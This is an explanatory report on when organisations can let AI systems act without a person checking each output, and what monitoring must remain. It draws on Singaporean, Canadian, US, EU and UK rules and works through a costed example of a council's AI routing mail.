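# Running AI without human review of each output in low-impact settings, and the monitoring that must remain

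## What it means to run AI without checking each output

Organisations use AI systems to sort, answer and label large numbers of letters, forms, photographs and requests for help. The cautious way to run such a system is individual review, in which a person checks each output before it takes effect. For example, a clerk reads a letter and confirms the office the software has picked before sending it on. In unreviewed operation, each output takes effect at once, and people monitor the system as a whole.

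Running AI without checking each output suits low-impact work, where a wrong output would cause only minor, brief and reversible harm to anyone it could affect. This includes sorting holiday photographs into folders but excludes deciding housing benefit claims, even if wrong refusals are rare.

### Reviewing outputs and monitoring a system

Running AI without checking each output means giving up individual review but keeping monitoring. Both are called "human oversight", and people who disagree about it often have different activities in mind. Individual review is meant to stop a particular mistake before it reaches anyone. People who monitor a system examine many outputs together, mostly after they have taken effect, to learn what share are wrong, whether that share is growing, and whether the mistakes fall on one kind of case.

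Monitoring happens too late to prevent an individual error. If the software sends a letter to the wrong office on Monday and an auditor finds it on Thursday, the letter is still three days late. So running AI without checking each output only makes sense where such a delay matters little.

Reviewing outputs individually is also a poor way to notice overall trends. Suppose twenty clerks each check 500 letters a day, and the software's error rate (the share of its outputs that a careful, independent reviewer would judge wrong) rises from 2% to 3%. Even if the clerks catch every mistake, each now corrects about fifteen letters a day instead of ten, which a clerk could easily put down to an odd day's post. The change is obvious in the total, which rises from 200 to 300 a day, but only if someone adds up the corrections. An organisation that reviews every output therefore still needs monitoring.

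An organisation needs monitoring more once it stops reviewing each output. While the clerks were checking outputs, their corrections also provided data about the software, whether or not anyone used it. Once they stop, mistakes show up only in occasional complaints, so someone has to look for them deliberately.

### In, over and out of the loop

The usual terms describe three degrees of human involvement. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, defines each clearly.

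With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition before making the final decision. A human over the loop supervises and can take control when the system runs into something unexpected. For example, a satellite navigation device offers several routes and the driver picks one, but the driver can change the settings on the way if the road is congested. With the human out of the loop, nobody oversees the execution of decisions, and PDPC says the AI has full control "without the option of human override". For example, an online shop's software suggests products to customers based on their profiles, and no employee approves the suggestions.

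The sensible reading of that clause is that nobody can override a single decision, because nobody sees it in time, but people still supervise the model that makes it. The stricter reading, that nobody can stop the system at all, doesn't fit the Commission's own cases. Grab, a Singapore company whose software matches drivers with passengers, has to make over 5,000 trip allocations every minute, and a poor match seldom puts anyone's life at risk. It chose to leave humans out of the loop "while continuously reviewing the AI model". In another case, an online food shop automates its recommendations entirely but still reassesses at regular intervals how likely and how severe the harm could be. The Commission also advises active monitoring, review and tuning for any model in real use.

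Unreviewed operation departs from the Singapore wording on exactly this point. People can always suspend the system, and they have a fallback, another way of doing the work while it is off. In the three-part vocabulary, the human is out of the loop for the single output and over the loop for the system. (The navigation example is a slightly awkward fit for the second half of that, since the driver sits in front of every route the device proposes. A supervisor of unreviewed operation may never see most of the outputs.)

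The framework is old for this field, but Singapore's Civil Service College considers it still relevant for traditional AI systems, which predict, rank or classify (*Governing AI*). In January 2026, Singapore announced a further framework, building on the first, for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as updating a database or starting a payment, as Crowdfund Insider reported in *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026). Agents require finer distinctions between levels of autonomy, but the difference between approving an action and supervising the system that takes it still applies.

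### Why organisations stop checking

Sometimes reviewing each output is impossible. No one can approve eighty trip allocations a second, and PDPC says human review is also unfeasible in high-speed financial trading. More often, review is possible but expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a figure from the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. MongoDB, as a software vendor, has an interest in that figure, and Pan expects it to differ between workflows.

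Checking each output may also be less effective than intended, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a habit known as automation bias. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes a UK parliamentary committee's warning that the mere presence of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggest that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

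The US Department of Transportation (DOT) has debated human review of AI more openly than most. At a panel in January 2026, Justin Ubert, an official at its Federal Transit Administration, noted that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, according to a ProPublica article that Undark (2026) reprinted. In May, Ankur Saini went further. He is the chief technology officer for several DOT units, including the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking and bus companies. He told a conference that the agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year, and that for the most ambitious uses of AI he saw no option but to take the human out of the loop, because "otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," as quoted in FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*.

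Half a million inspections a year is about 2,000 per working day. That number can hardly include every roadside check of a truck, since Land Line's *FMCSA releases pocket guide full of industry stats* (2018) put state and federal inspections at nearly 3.5 million in a single year. Saini was probably counting something narrower, but his case does not depend on the exact count. The agency believes that many fraudulent carriers currently escape inspection, and it wants AI agents to handle low-risk steps such as asking a carrier for its documents. If no employee has time to send those requests today, the alternative to an unreviewed request is no request. A mistaken request would give an honest carrier some extra paperwork, but a mistaken finding of fraud could put it out of business, and the volume of inspections would not justify leaving that finding to software.

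Saini seems to accept this. He spoke of layering the work so that "benign decisions can be offloaded", and he acknowledged that a federal agency must be able to explain its decisions. He was describing an ambition, and only a month earlier FedScoop had reported that the motor carrier agency had priorities other than AI, chiefly moving some 60 applications onto seven platforms.

Officials elsewhere disagreed with the direction. "We'll never take the human being out of the equation," said Melody Bell, who was running a business centre at the Department of Energy. Tiffany Swygert, of the agency that administers Medicare and Medicaid, said that her agency would never replace humans because its work is too complex. Officials at the FBI and at Immigration and Customs Enforcement had voiced hesitation about AI agents in general. Only some of these objections conflict with Saini's view, because a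 department can keep all its employees, and keep them responsible for the result, without having one of them approve each request for documents. Swygert's point about complexity is the more serious objection, because it raises the question of whether the supposedly simple tasks can be separated from the difficult ones, which has to be judged task by task.

DOT's written rules are more conservative than Saini's remarks. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which is dated August but leaves the day it takes effect blank, requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results that go into a final action document. A routine request to a carrier would presumably fall outside that rule. The policy requires monitoring separately, as a phase in the life of every system. It also ties the required degree of oversight to the frequency, persistence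 and impact of use, so frequent use calls for more oversight, whereas Saini treats high volume as the reason to take the human out. The two positions are compatible only if "oversight" can mean monitoring as well as individual review.

The same dispute came up again at an event in October 2026, this time over staffing. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" because government no longer has the people for it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted the tools to do the work and then report back, but he also said that agents should have minimal privileges and that the department should monitor its networks and tools continuously. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection disagreed, saying that a human has "always to be in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026, *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access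 Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*). Felipe Fernandez, of the security company Fortinet Federal, added that the employees responsible for an agent need a way to stop it, which is compatible with either view.

A staff shortage explains why an agency would want to stop checking each output, but it doesn't show that the agency can do so safely. It should also raise some doubt, because monitoring takes staff too. An agency that stops reviewing individual outputs for lack of staff, and has nobody to monitor the system either, is running the software unattended.

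### A council's mail

A made-up example with round numbers makes much of this easier to judge. A city council receives 10,000 messages every working day, by e-mail, web form and scanned letter, and uses an AI system to send each one to one of 12 offices.

The AI sends 2% of the messages to the wrong office, or 200 a day. The human sorters who did the job before it misrouted 3%, or 300 a day. Each misrouted message costs the council 4 euros, mostly for the time of the person who opens it and passes it on, and delays the sender's answer by two days. On ordinary mail, the AI's mistakes cost the council about 800 euros a day, compared with about 1,200 for the sorters' mistakes. Waiting two extra days for an answer about a parking permit is a small harm, and it ends when the message reaches the right desk.

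Ten of the 10,000 messages are urgent, for example because somebody smells gas in a stairwell or a family faces eviction in the morning. Misrouting one of these costs about 5,000 euros on average. If the AI misroutes urgent messages at the same 2% rate as the rest, it will misroute one every five working days, which averages 1,000 euros a day. Errors on this thousandth of the mail would then cost more than all the AI's other mistakes combined.

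The AI may misroute urgent messages at a different rate from the others, and the council cannot tell from the overall error rate. The AI could misroute all ten urgent messages every day, at a cost of 50,000 euros, and the error rate would still be 2% if it misrouted only 190 of the others. The comparison with the human sorters has the same problem, because a person who misroutes more parking permit messages than the AI may well notice the word "gas". The council cannot simply set the urgent messages aside for a person to handle, because something has to recognise them first.

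The council therefore has to decide in stages. It first judges whether all or part of the use is low-impact and lawful, then estimates what checking each message would catch and how much it would cost. Before the checks stop, it gathers evidence on the AI's errors and decides which messages will still go to a person. Once the rest go out unreviewed, it checks samples of them, watches for change and looks for harms that no single message would reveal. If the AI is ever to act on the mail as well as sort it, the limits need to be tighter. These stages all depend on a boundary, the written rule for what may go without individual review, which the council has to revisit and be ready to tighten.

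## Judging whether a use is low-impact and whether the law allows it

An organisation has to classify each use of an AI system separately, because the same software can be low-impact in one use and high-impact in another. For example, a program that recognises the subject of a letter can choose which office should answer it. If the program is also used to choose which letters get no answer, its mistakes do far more damage.

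Classifying a use by its impact comes before measuring its accuracy, because an error rate measures how often errors happen but not their consequences. Whether the law allows the use is a separate question, because some decisions need legal safeguards or a person's judgement even when everyone in the organisation is sure that the harm is small.

### Six tests of impact

Judging whether a use is low-impact starts with the worst plausible error. The council's AI handles 2.5 million messages in a year of 250 working days, so even a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 messages is plausible, because it will happen about 25 times a year. The clerks who sort the mail today probably know best what the worst case looks like. In this council, it is a message about a smell of gas that goes to the parking office's inbox and sits unread over the weekend.

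Then the council asks whether anyone can undo the error. An office can forward a misrouted letter, though it will arrive late, and can usually repay money that it wrongly withheld. But correcting an error does not always undo the harm. A family that loses its flat because a payment came three months late does not get the flat back when the money arrives. If a letter discloses the address of a woman hiding from a violent husband, nobody can make the address secret again.

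How long an error lasts is a separate matter from how quickly it can be corrected. A wrong entry in an address register, for example, can take a minute to correct but remain for years if nobody corrects it.

How long an error lasts depends largely on whether anyone would notice it. If the AI sends a letter about school meals to the parking office, staff there will see the mistake when they open it and have every reason to pass it on, so the letter reaches the right desk within days. But if the AI files the same letter as spam, nobody opens it, and the parent who wrote it may conclude that the council is slow. The letter may then never reach the right desk. Each mistake counts as one error in a table of results, despite this difference.

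Noticing an error is of little use unless the affected person can get it corrected. They have to know whom to tell, and whoever answers needs the authority to change the result. The number of errors corrected also depends on how many people appeal. If one wronged person in fifty does, appeals correct at most 2% of the errors. Someone who would call about a missing refund of 400 euros may not bother for 15 euros, and people who are ill or read the language badly let much larger sums go.

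The last test is how many people an error could reach. Twenty clerks make twenty different sets of mistakes, whereas software that misreads a phrase misreads it in every letter that contains it. (Some harms become visible only across a whole group of outputs, and an organisation has to look for them separately.)

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because good answers on the other tests don't make up for a worst plausible error that is grave or that nobody would notice. Wide reach mostly lowers the severity of error that an organisation should tolerate. It doesn't rule out a use on its own, since a million people can each receive a slightly unhelpful film recommendation without serious harm.

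A use can also fail in part. The council's ordinary mail passes all six tests, but the few urgent messages mixed in with it do not.

### Singapore's matrix

PDPC, the Singapore commission whose framework defines a human in, over and out of the loop, offers a simpler method for choosing among the three. An organisation places its use in a two-by-two matrix by rating the probability and the severity of harm as high or low. What counts as harm depends on the sector, and could be a wrong diagnosis in a hospital or a wrong shirt recommendation in a clothes shop.

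PDPC's worked example is an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically, based on customers' browsing and past purchases. The harm is a recommendation that doesn't meet the customer's perceived needs. Its severity is low, since the customer still decides whether to buy. Its probability may be high or low, depending on how good the software is, but either way the low severity is enough to justify leaving humans out of the loop. The shop then reviews that choice regularly, reassessing the severity and probability of the harm and taking account of changes in social norms and values.

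The example works because PDPC defines the harm so narrowly. A customer who buys only nut-free food could be recommended something containing nuts, and making the final choice herself protects her only if she reads the label. PDPC acknowledges that it chose a simple example with clear-cut values and invites organisations to try the method on harder cases.

PDPC also lists factors beyond probability and severity: the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible, whether people can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible. The list omits the harm's duration and the chance that someone would notice it. Feasibility fits poorly in the list because a crash is no less serious when a driverless car's decisions are hard to review. PDPC addresses this separately, advising that a person should be able to take control of a safety-critical system or, failing that, that the system should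 be able to shut down safely.

In PDPC's company case on Suade Labs, the matrix supports human review, unlike in the case of Grab's trip allocations. Suade sells AI that helps banks interpret financial regulation and produce the reports regulators require. A wrong suggestion could put a client in breach of the law, and recognizing the error takes expert knowledge, so Suade keeps a human in the loop.

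### Canada's four levels

Canada requires its federal departments to make a similar judgement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes, or helps an official to make, administrative decisions, which are those that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It sorts these systems into four levels, which determine whether a person must take the final decision. The descriptions below come from the 2023 text, and the score ranges come from the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that departments use to find a system's level.

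| Level | Effect on people | Usual duration | Share of maximum score | Who takes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | 0–25% | Software may |
| II | Moderate | Short-term, likely reversible | 26–50% | Software may |
| III | High | Ongoing, hard to reverse | 51–75% | A person must |
| IV | Very high | Perpetual and irreversible | 76–100% | A person must |

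The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data account for up to 55 of those points, and questions about the impact on people account for up to 52. The rest come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy measures. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score.

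Because the questionnaire adds risks together, a modest score on technical matters can offset a severe effect on people. A project with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or about 36% of the total, and would need roughly 26 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Most serious projects would get those points because they tend to use personal data from several sources, but some could still fall below Level III.

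The mitigation discount can matter even more. A project with 96 risk points scores 57%, which is Level III, so a person has to make the final decision. The discount lowers it to about 82 points, or 48%, which is Level II, where the final decision doesn't need a person. A mitigation measure such as an audit trail is worth having, but it doesn't make the refusal of a permit any less serious for the applicant.

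Departments that don't know an answer are also instructed, strangely, to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, it makes a project look safer the less its owners know about it.

The Secretariat amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing and monitoring, more transparency, and more accountability for senior officials among the amendment's aims. A draft from the previous year, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At Levels I and II it still allowed decisions without direct human involvement, but added that people take part in quality assurance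 and can override the system's decisions. The current questionnaire page cites different section numbers from the draft, so the draft should not be read as the adopted text.

Level I systems can run without human review of each output, but monitoring remains compulsory, which is the arrangement this report covers. The 2023 text requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, both to find unintended results and to check that the system complies with the law. The questionnaire page, updated in May 2026, confirms that testing, monitoring, legal consultation and a way for people to challenge decisions are baseline duties that don't vary with the level. The 2024 draft also directed departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use those records to find and correct problems.

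### A Level I assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show how much depends on the answers. They describe a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefit. New information about claims triggers about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model looks at ended or dormant claims and predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the recalculations in the "no change" group, and officers spend their time on the others. The project scored 30 points, which put it at Level I.

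The worst case the department identified is someone entitled to a higher benefit whom the model places in the "no change" group. It rated the economic impact as little to none and described the effects of the decision as reversible and most likely brief. The department can pay arrears, so "reversible" is fair, but "most likely brief" is doubtful because a claimant whose recalculation the department has closed has no particular reason to suspect a loss. Officers recalculate when a claimant enquires about a file, but someone who doesn't know that money is missing may never enquire, and then the loss is permanent. Apart from such enquiries, the main protection is the random spot checks that officers carry out on the "no change" group.

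The accuracy figure is also ambiguous. The department says the model correctly identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. This could mean that the model finds 90% of such claims, or that 90% of the claims it puts in the no-change group belong there. If it means the second, 10,000 of every 100,000 closed recalculations should have led to a change, up or down.

In the questionnaire, the department used the same paragraph to justify its ratings on reversibility and duration, on rights, and on equality and privacy. It said the project would reduce the backlog and free officers for more important work. That would help claimants who are owed money, because officers would reach them sooner instead of first working through hundreds of thousands of files that will change nothing. But a smaller backlog is not evidence that the errors are brief. The project may well deserve Level I, but that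 depends on the spot checks and the size of the missed payments, and the assessment gives no figures for either.

The federal procurement department used the same version of the questionnaire and rated an AI assistant for its backlog of pay cases at Level II (PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*). Under the 2023 text, neither project needs a human to make the final decision.

### The American definition of "high-impact"

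The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets a single threshold for US federal agencies. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. This includes effects on civil liberties, privacy, health, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. Agencies must test high-impact systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal.

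The classification depends largely on what counts as a "principal basis" for a decision. A score that officials follow in nearly every case probably qualifies, even if the procedure manual calls it something else. A summary that an official reads along with the whole file probably does not. In the Department of Transportation's plans for trucking companies, an automatic request for documents would most likely fall outside the definition, and a finding of fraud would fall inside it.

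The memorandum is more useful for identifying uses that should not run without review than for identifying those that can. A use without a "significant effect" may still cause moderate harm that nobody notices, which the six tests would catch but the federal definition does not.

### Legal and similarly significant effects

In the European Union, the main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Each exception requires safeguards, which for contract and consent include the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own view and to contest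 the decision.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an authority refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. This is true whatever the amount, so refusing a benefit of 40 euros has a legal effect. A "similarly significant" effect does not change legal rights but matters about as much to the person, for example the rejection of a job or loan application. Regulators look at how far the decision affects the person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes anyone. EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists eligibility for social benefits, medical diagnoses, recruitment and credit approvals among its examples of consequential automated decisions.

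Having an employee approve each result does not by itself take a decision outside Article 22. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes the European regulators' guidelines, which warn that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant information. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) describes this as a requirement of substantive human participation.

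This is because the rules depend on who actually makes the decision. If an employee confirms 400 refusals an hour, each gets nine seconds, and the software has made the decision. The organisation then pays for a reviewer and still owes people every safeguard that applies to automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it, so a company can fall under Article 22 even if it refuses no one itself.

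In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new version would list the cases in which organisations may take solely automated decisions, and clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. That clarification would help an online lender more than a council, whose decisions about benefits don't arise from a contract.

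### The United Kingdom's more permissive rule

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which permit most significant automated decisions as long as safeguards are in place.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a decision with only a token reviewer still counts as solely automated in British law too. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

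Article 22B keeps stricter conditions for sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. An organisation can base a significant automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. Article 22C sets safeguards for every significant automated decision based on personal data, sensitive or not. People must be told about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect, so the meaning of both terms could change without a new Act.

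A British council could therefore refuse a small benefit automatically if it provided the four safeguards, used no sensitive data and complied with the law on that benefit. Doing so may still be unwise, because every safeguard except the information depends on the applicant taking action, and many applicants who are wrongly refused will believe the decision is right.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies in addition to the GDPR and regulates systems according to their purpose. The Council of the EU describes the Act as a set of common rules to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. An annex lists high-risk purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring, the classification of emergency calls, and decisions about eligibility for essential public benefits.

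Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed purpose if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, and the Act's recitals give the examples of sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates among many applications. It can also qualify if it does preparatory work or improves something a person has already finished. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and a provider that relies on the exemption has to document its assessment.

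The council's mail routing probably doesn't need the exemption, because routing letters isn't a listed purpose. A feature that detected emergencies and ranked them for the fire service would bring the system closer to the list. But the rest of the mail is only safe to route without review if urgent messages are recognised. Forwarding a suspected emergency to a person who decides what to do with it would be easier to defend than letting the AI set the order of response.

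Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisations must also monitor how the system works, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

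Neither article requires a person to approve each output, apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system could run without review of each output, provided that the people supervising it can really intervene, but the GDPR may forbid this.

These duties do not yet apply. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a compromise amending the Act (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

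### Three uses compared

Suppose the council also pays low-income families 40 euros a year towards school supplies, and somebody proposes letting the AI refuse applications by itself. The table compares this proposal with the mail routing and an online shop's product recommendations.

| Test | Ordinary mail routing | Product recommendations | Refusing the 40-euro benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible error | An answer comes two days late | An irrelevant suggestion | A poor family goes without money it is owed |
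| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by forwarding | Nothing to undo | Yes, but perhaps after the school year has begun |
| How long does it last? | Days | Seconds | Often for good |
| Would anyone notice? | The office that opens the letter | The customer | Perhaps nobody |
| Can the person get it corrected? | Seldom needs to | Ignores it | Only by appealing |
| How many could it reach? | 200 a day | Every customer | Every applicant of the same kind |
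| Legal or similar effect? | No | Rarely | Yes |

The mail routing passes, except for urgent messages. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that sends an e-mail to an inbox based on defined keywords, but includes software that triages applications by complexity using criteria the machine has set. The council's AI learned its own criteria from old mail, so it resembles the keyword filter in its task and the triage system in its method. As long as it only chooses the office, and every letter gets the same treatment on arrival, the task seems the better basis for deciding whether such a directive would cover it.

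Product recommendations qualify as low-impact even more easily, as long as the products are harmless. If a betting company recommends new games to its heaviest losers, however, their freedom to decline offers little protection, and the effect on them could well count as significant.

The benefit refusal is not low-impact, even though the sum is small. A refused family cannot tell that the software misread its payslip, and may reasonably conclude that it doesn't qualify. It might then not apply next year, so a single error can cost it more than 40 euros. The refusal is also a decision about a legal entitlement, which brings it under Article 22.

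The council could still automate part of the work by letting the AI approve the clear cases and send every proposed refusal to a person. A wrong approval would then cost the council 40 euros and hurt no family, and the council is the party best able to bear the loss and detect the mistake. The council would still need a legal basis for automatic approvals, because approvals also have a legal effect and neither the GDPR nor the UK's general rule is limited to unfavourable decisions (the separate British rule for law enforcement is).

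### How classification goes wrong

Judging a use by its average case is a common mistake, because a few grave errors barely change the average when there are thousands of trivial ones. A misrouted message costs the council only about 9 euros on average, even with the urgent messages included. That average is useful for budgeting, but it can't settle whether the use is low-impact.

It is also risky to let a project's owner fill in the assessment form alone. Owners know the system best, but they want it to go ahead, and they may know little about the people it affects. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often oversaw Canada's earlier assessments. Officials involved in the process told the Forum that technical experts without a background in law or social impact may be poorly equipped for this work, and that assessments improve when legal and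 subject experts take part.

Canada also uses outside reviewers. Their checklist, the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist*, includes the question of whether discrepancies in a department's answers point to a different impact level. But neither the 2023 directive nor the 2024 draft requires this review at Level I, so a department that wrongly scores its project at the lowest level avoids the people most likely to correct the score. PDPC describes a similar arrangement at Mastercard, where a governance council examines projects that an initial scoring has marked as high-risk, and low-risk projects go straight to development. Skipping the full review for harmless projects, such as spam filters, is sensible because it saves experts' time. But these arrangements lack a quick second check of the score itself, which could be limited to a random sample of the projects rated low.

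Meta's plans for its own products show the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond, NPR, May 2025) reported that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's product risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously checked new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for privacy risks and possible harm to users. Under the plan, a product team would complete a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those requirements.

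Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complex issues. If so, the plan is an ordinary case of running AI without reviewing each output. According to NPR's documents, however, Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

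Meta's reply doesn't fully answer Krieger's objection. A risk review is supposed to find out whether a product change is low-risk, but under the plan the answer starts from what the product team writes in the questionnaire. A team that overlooks a danger to teenagers will not mention it there, and the automated review may have no other way to detect it. Most changes to an app as large as Instagram are probably trivial, and 90% may even be the right share to automate if the remaining 10% are chosen well, but the reply gave no evidence about how well they are chosen.

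Finally, organisations reuse systems for higher-impact work without classifying them again. The Canadian scope guide treats a system as new if a department applies it to a different service or group of clients, or passes it to another department. Routine maintenance doesn't count, and neither does retraining that leaves the system working much as before. The council could easily miss such a change. Suppose its AI labels each message by subject to route it, and the benefits office later starts closing every message labelled "no reply needed". The software and its error rate haven't changed. But a mistake that used to delay a message by two days now means the sender never gets an answer, and the office that would have noticed the mistake no longer opens the message.

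## What checking each output catches and what it costs

If the council lets its AI route mail without individual review, it saves the clerks' time but loses the corrections they would have made. In purely financial terms, reviewing an output is worthwhile when

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of one review.

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. Suppose a clerk's time for each check costs the council 0.40 euros, and the clerk catches 70% of errors. If the AI misroutes 2% of ordinary messages and each error costs 4 euros, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.70 × 4 = 0.056 euros, about a seventh of its cost. For 10,000 messages a day, the council would spend 4,000 euros to save about 560.

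If a check costs 0.40 euros, clerks catch 70% of errors and each error costs 4 euros, checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.40 / (0.70 × 4), or 14.3%. An AI that misrouted one message in seven would justify checking every message, though replacing it would be better. At an error rate of 2%, checking pays only when an error costs more than about 29 euros. Better clerks wouldn't make checking worthwhile at 4 euros per error, because even catching every mistake would save only 0.08 euros per message, less than the 0.40 euros each check costs.

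### The ten urgent messages

An error in one of the council's ten daily urgent messages costs about 5,000 euros, so checking each one recovers 0.02 × 0.70 × 5,000 = 70 euros, or 175 times the 0.40 euros the check costs. Averaged over all the post, a check recovers only about 0.13 euros. A manager who looked only at that average would stop all the checks, including those on urgent messages.

Since the council can't know in advance which messages are urgent, suppose that a filter flags 300 a day, including nine of the ten. Checking the flagged messages costs 120 euros and recovers 9 × 70 = 630. The 291 false alarms hardly matter, since the filter could flag over 1,500 messages a day before the checks cost more than they recovered. (How to choose which messages go to a person is a subject of its own.)

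These checks cut the expected loss on urgent messages from about 1,000 euros a day to about 370. Of that remaining loss, 270 euros comes from errors the clerks miss and 100 from the message the filter misses. An urgent message goes astray about every 14 working days, compared with every five when nobody checks.

That estimate assumes that the AI is no more likely to misroute an urgent message when the filter misses it, which is probably too optimistic. If someone mentions a funny smell near the boiler in the last line of a complaint about bins, both the filter and the AI may overlook it. In the worst case, the filter misses every urgent message that the AI misroutes, and spending the 120 euros recovers none of them.

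### Losses that are hard to price

The figure of 4 euros per error includes almost nothing for the resident's two-day wait. Perhaps it should include more, but checking every message would pay for itself only if the wait were counted as a cost of about 25 euros, which seems high for a question about a parking permit.

Errors that nobody reports are a bigger problem for the estimate, because the council can only count losses it knows about. Suppose one misrouted message in ten never reaches the right desk, and its sender gives up. If each of those costs the sender 250 euros, for example in a missed subsidy, the average loss per misrouted message rises to nearly 29 euros and checking everything breaks even. A council that estimates losses from complaints will miss these cases. To find them, it would have to trace what happened to a sample of misrouted messages.

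Trust and dignity are even harder to express in euros. One story in the local paper about an eviction notice left in the parking office's inbox could make residents stop writing to the council, including those whose letters it handled correctly. Someone who writes about losing their home may also reasonably want a person to read the letter, even if that person would send it to the same office. The formula can't measure how much this is worth. But the wish for a human reader doesn't justify a rushed check, because a clerk who glances at the subject line and clicks "approve" hasn't really read the letter.

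### How many errors reviewers catch

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and real catch rates vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammogram experiment that produced the best-known low figures. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and an AI that is wrong in 30% of cases would be unusually bad, so these figures don't apply directly to practice.

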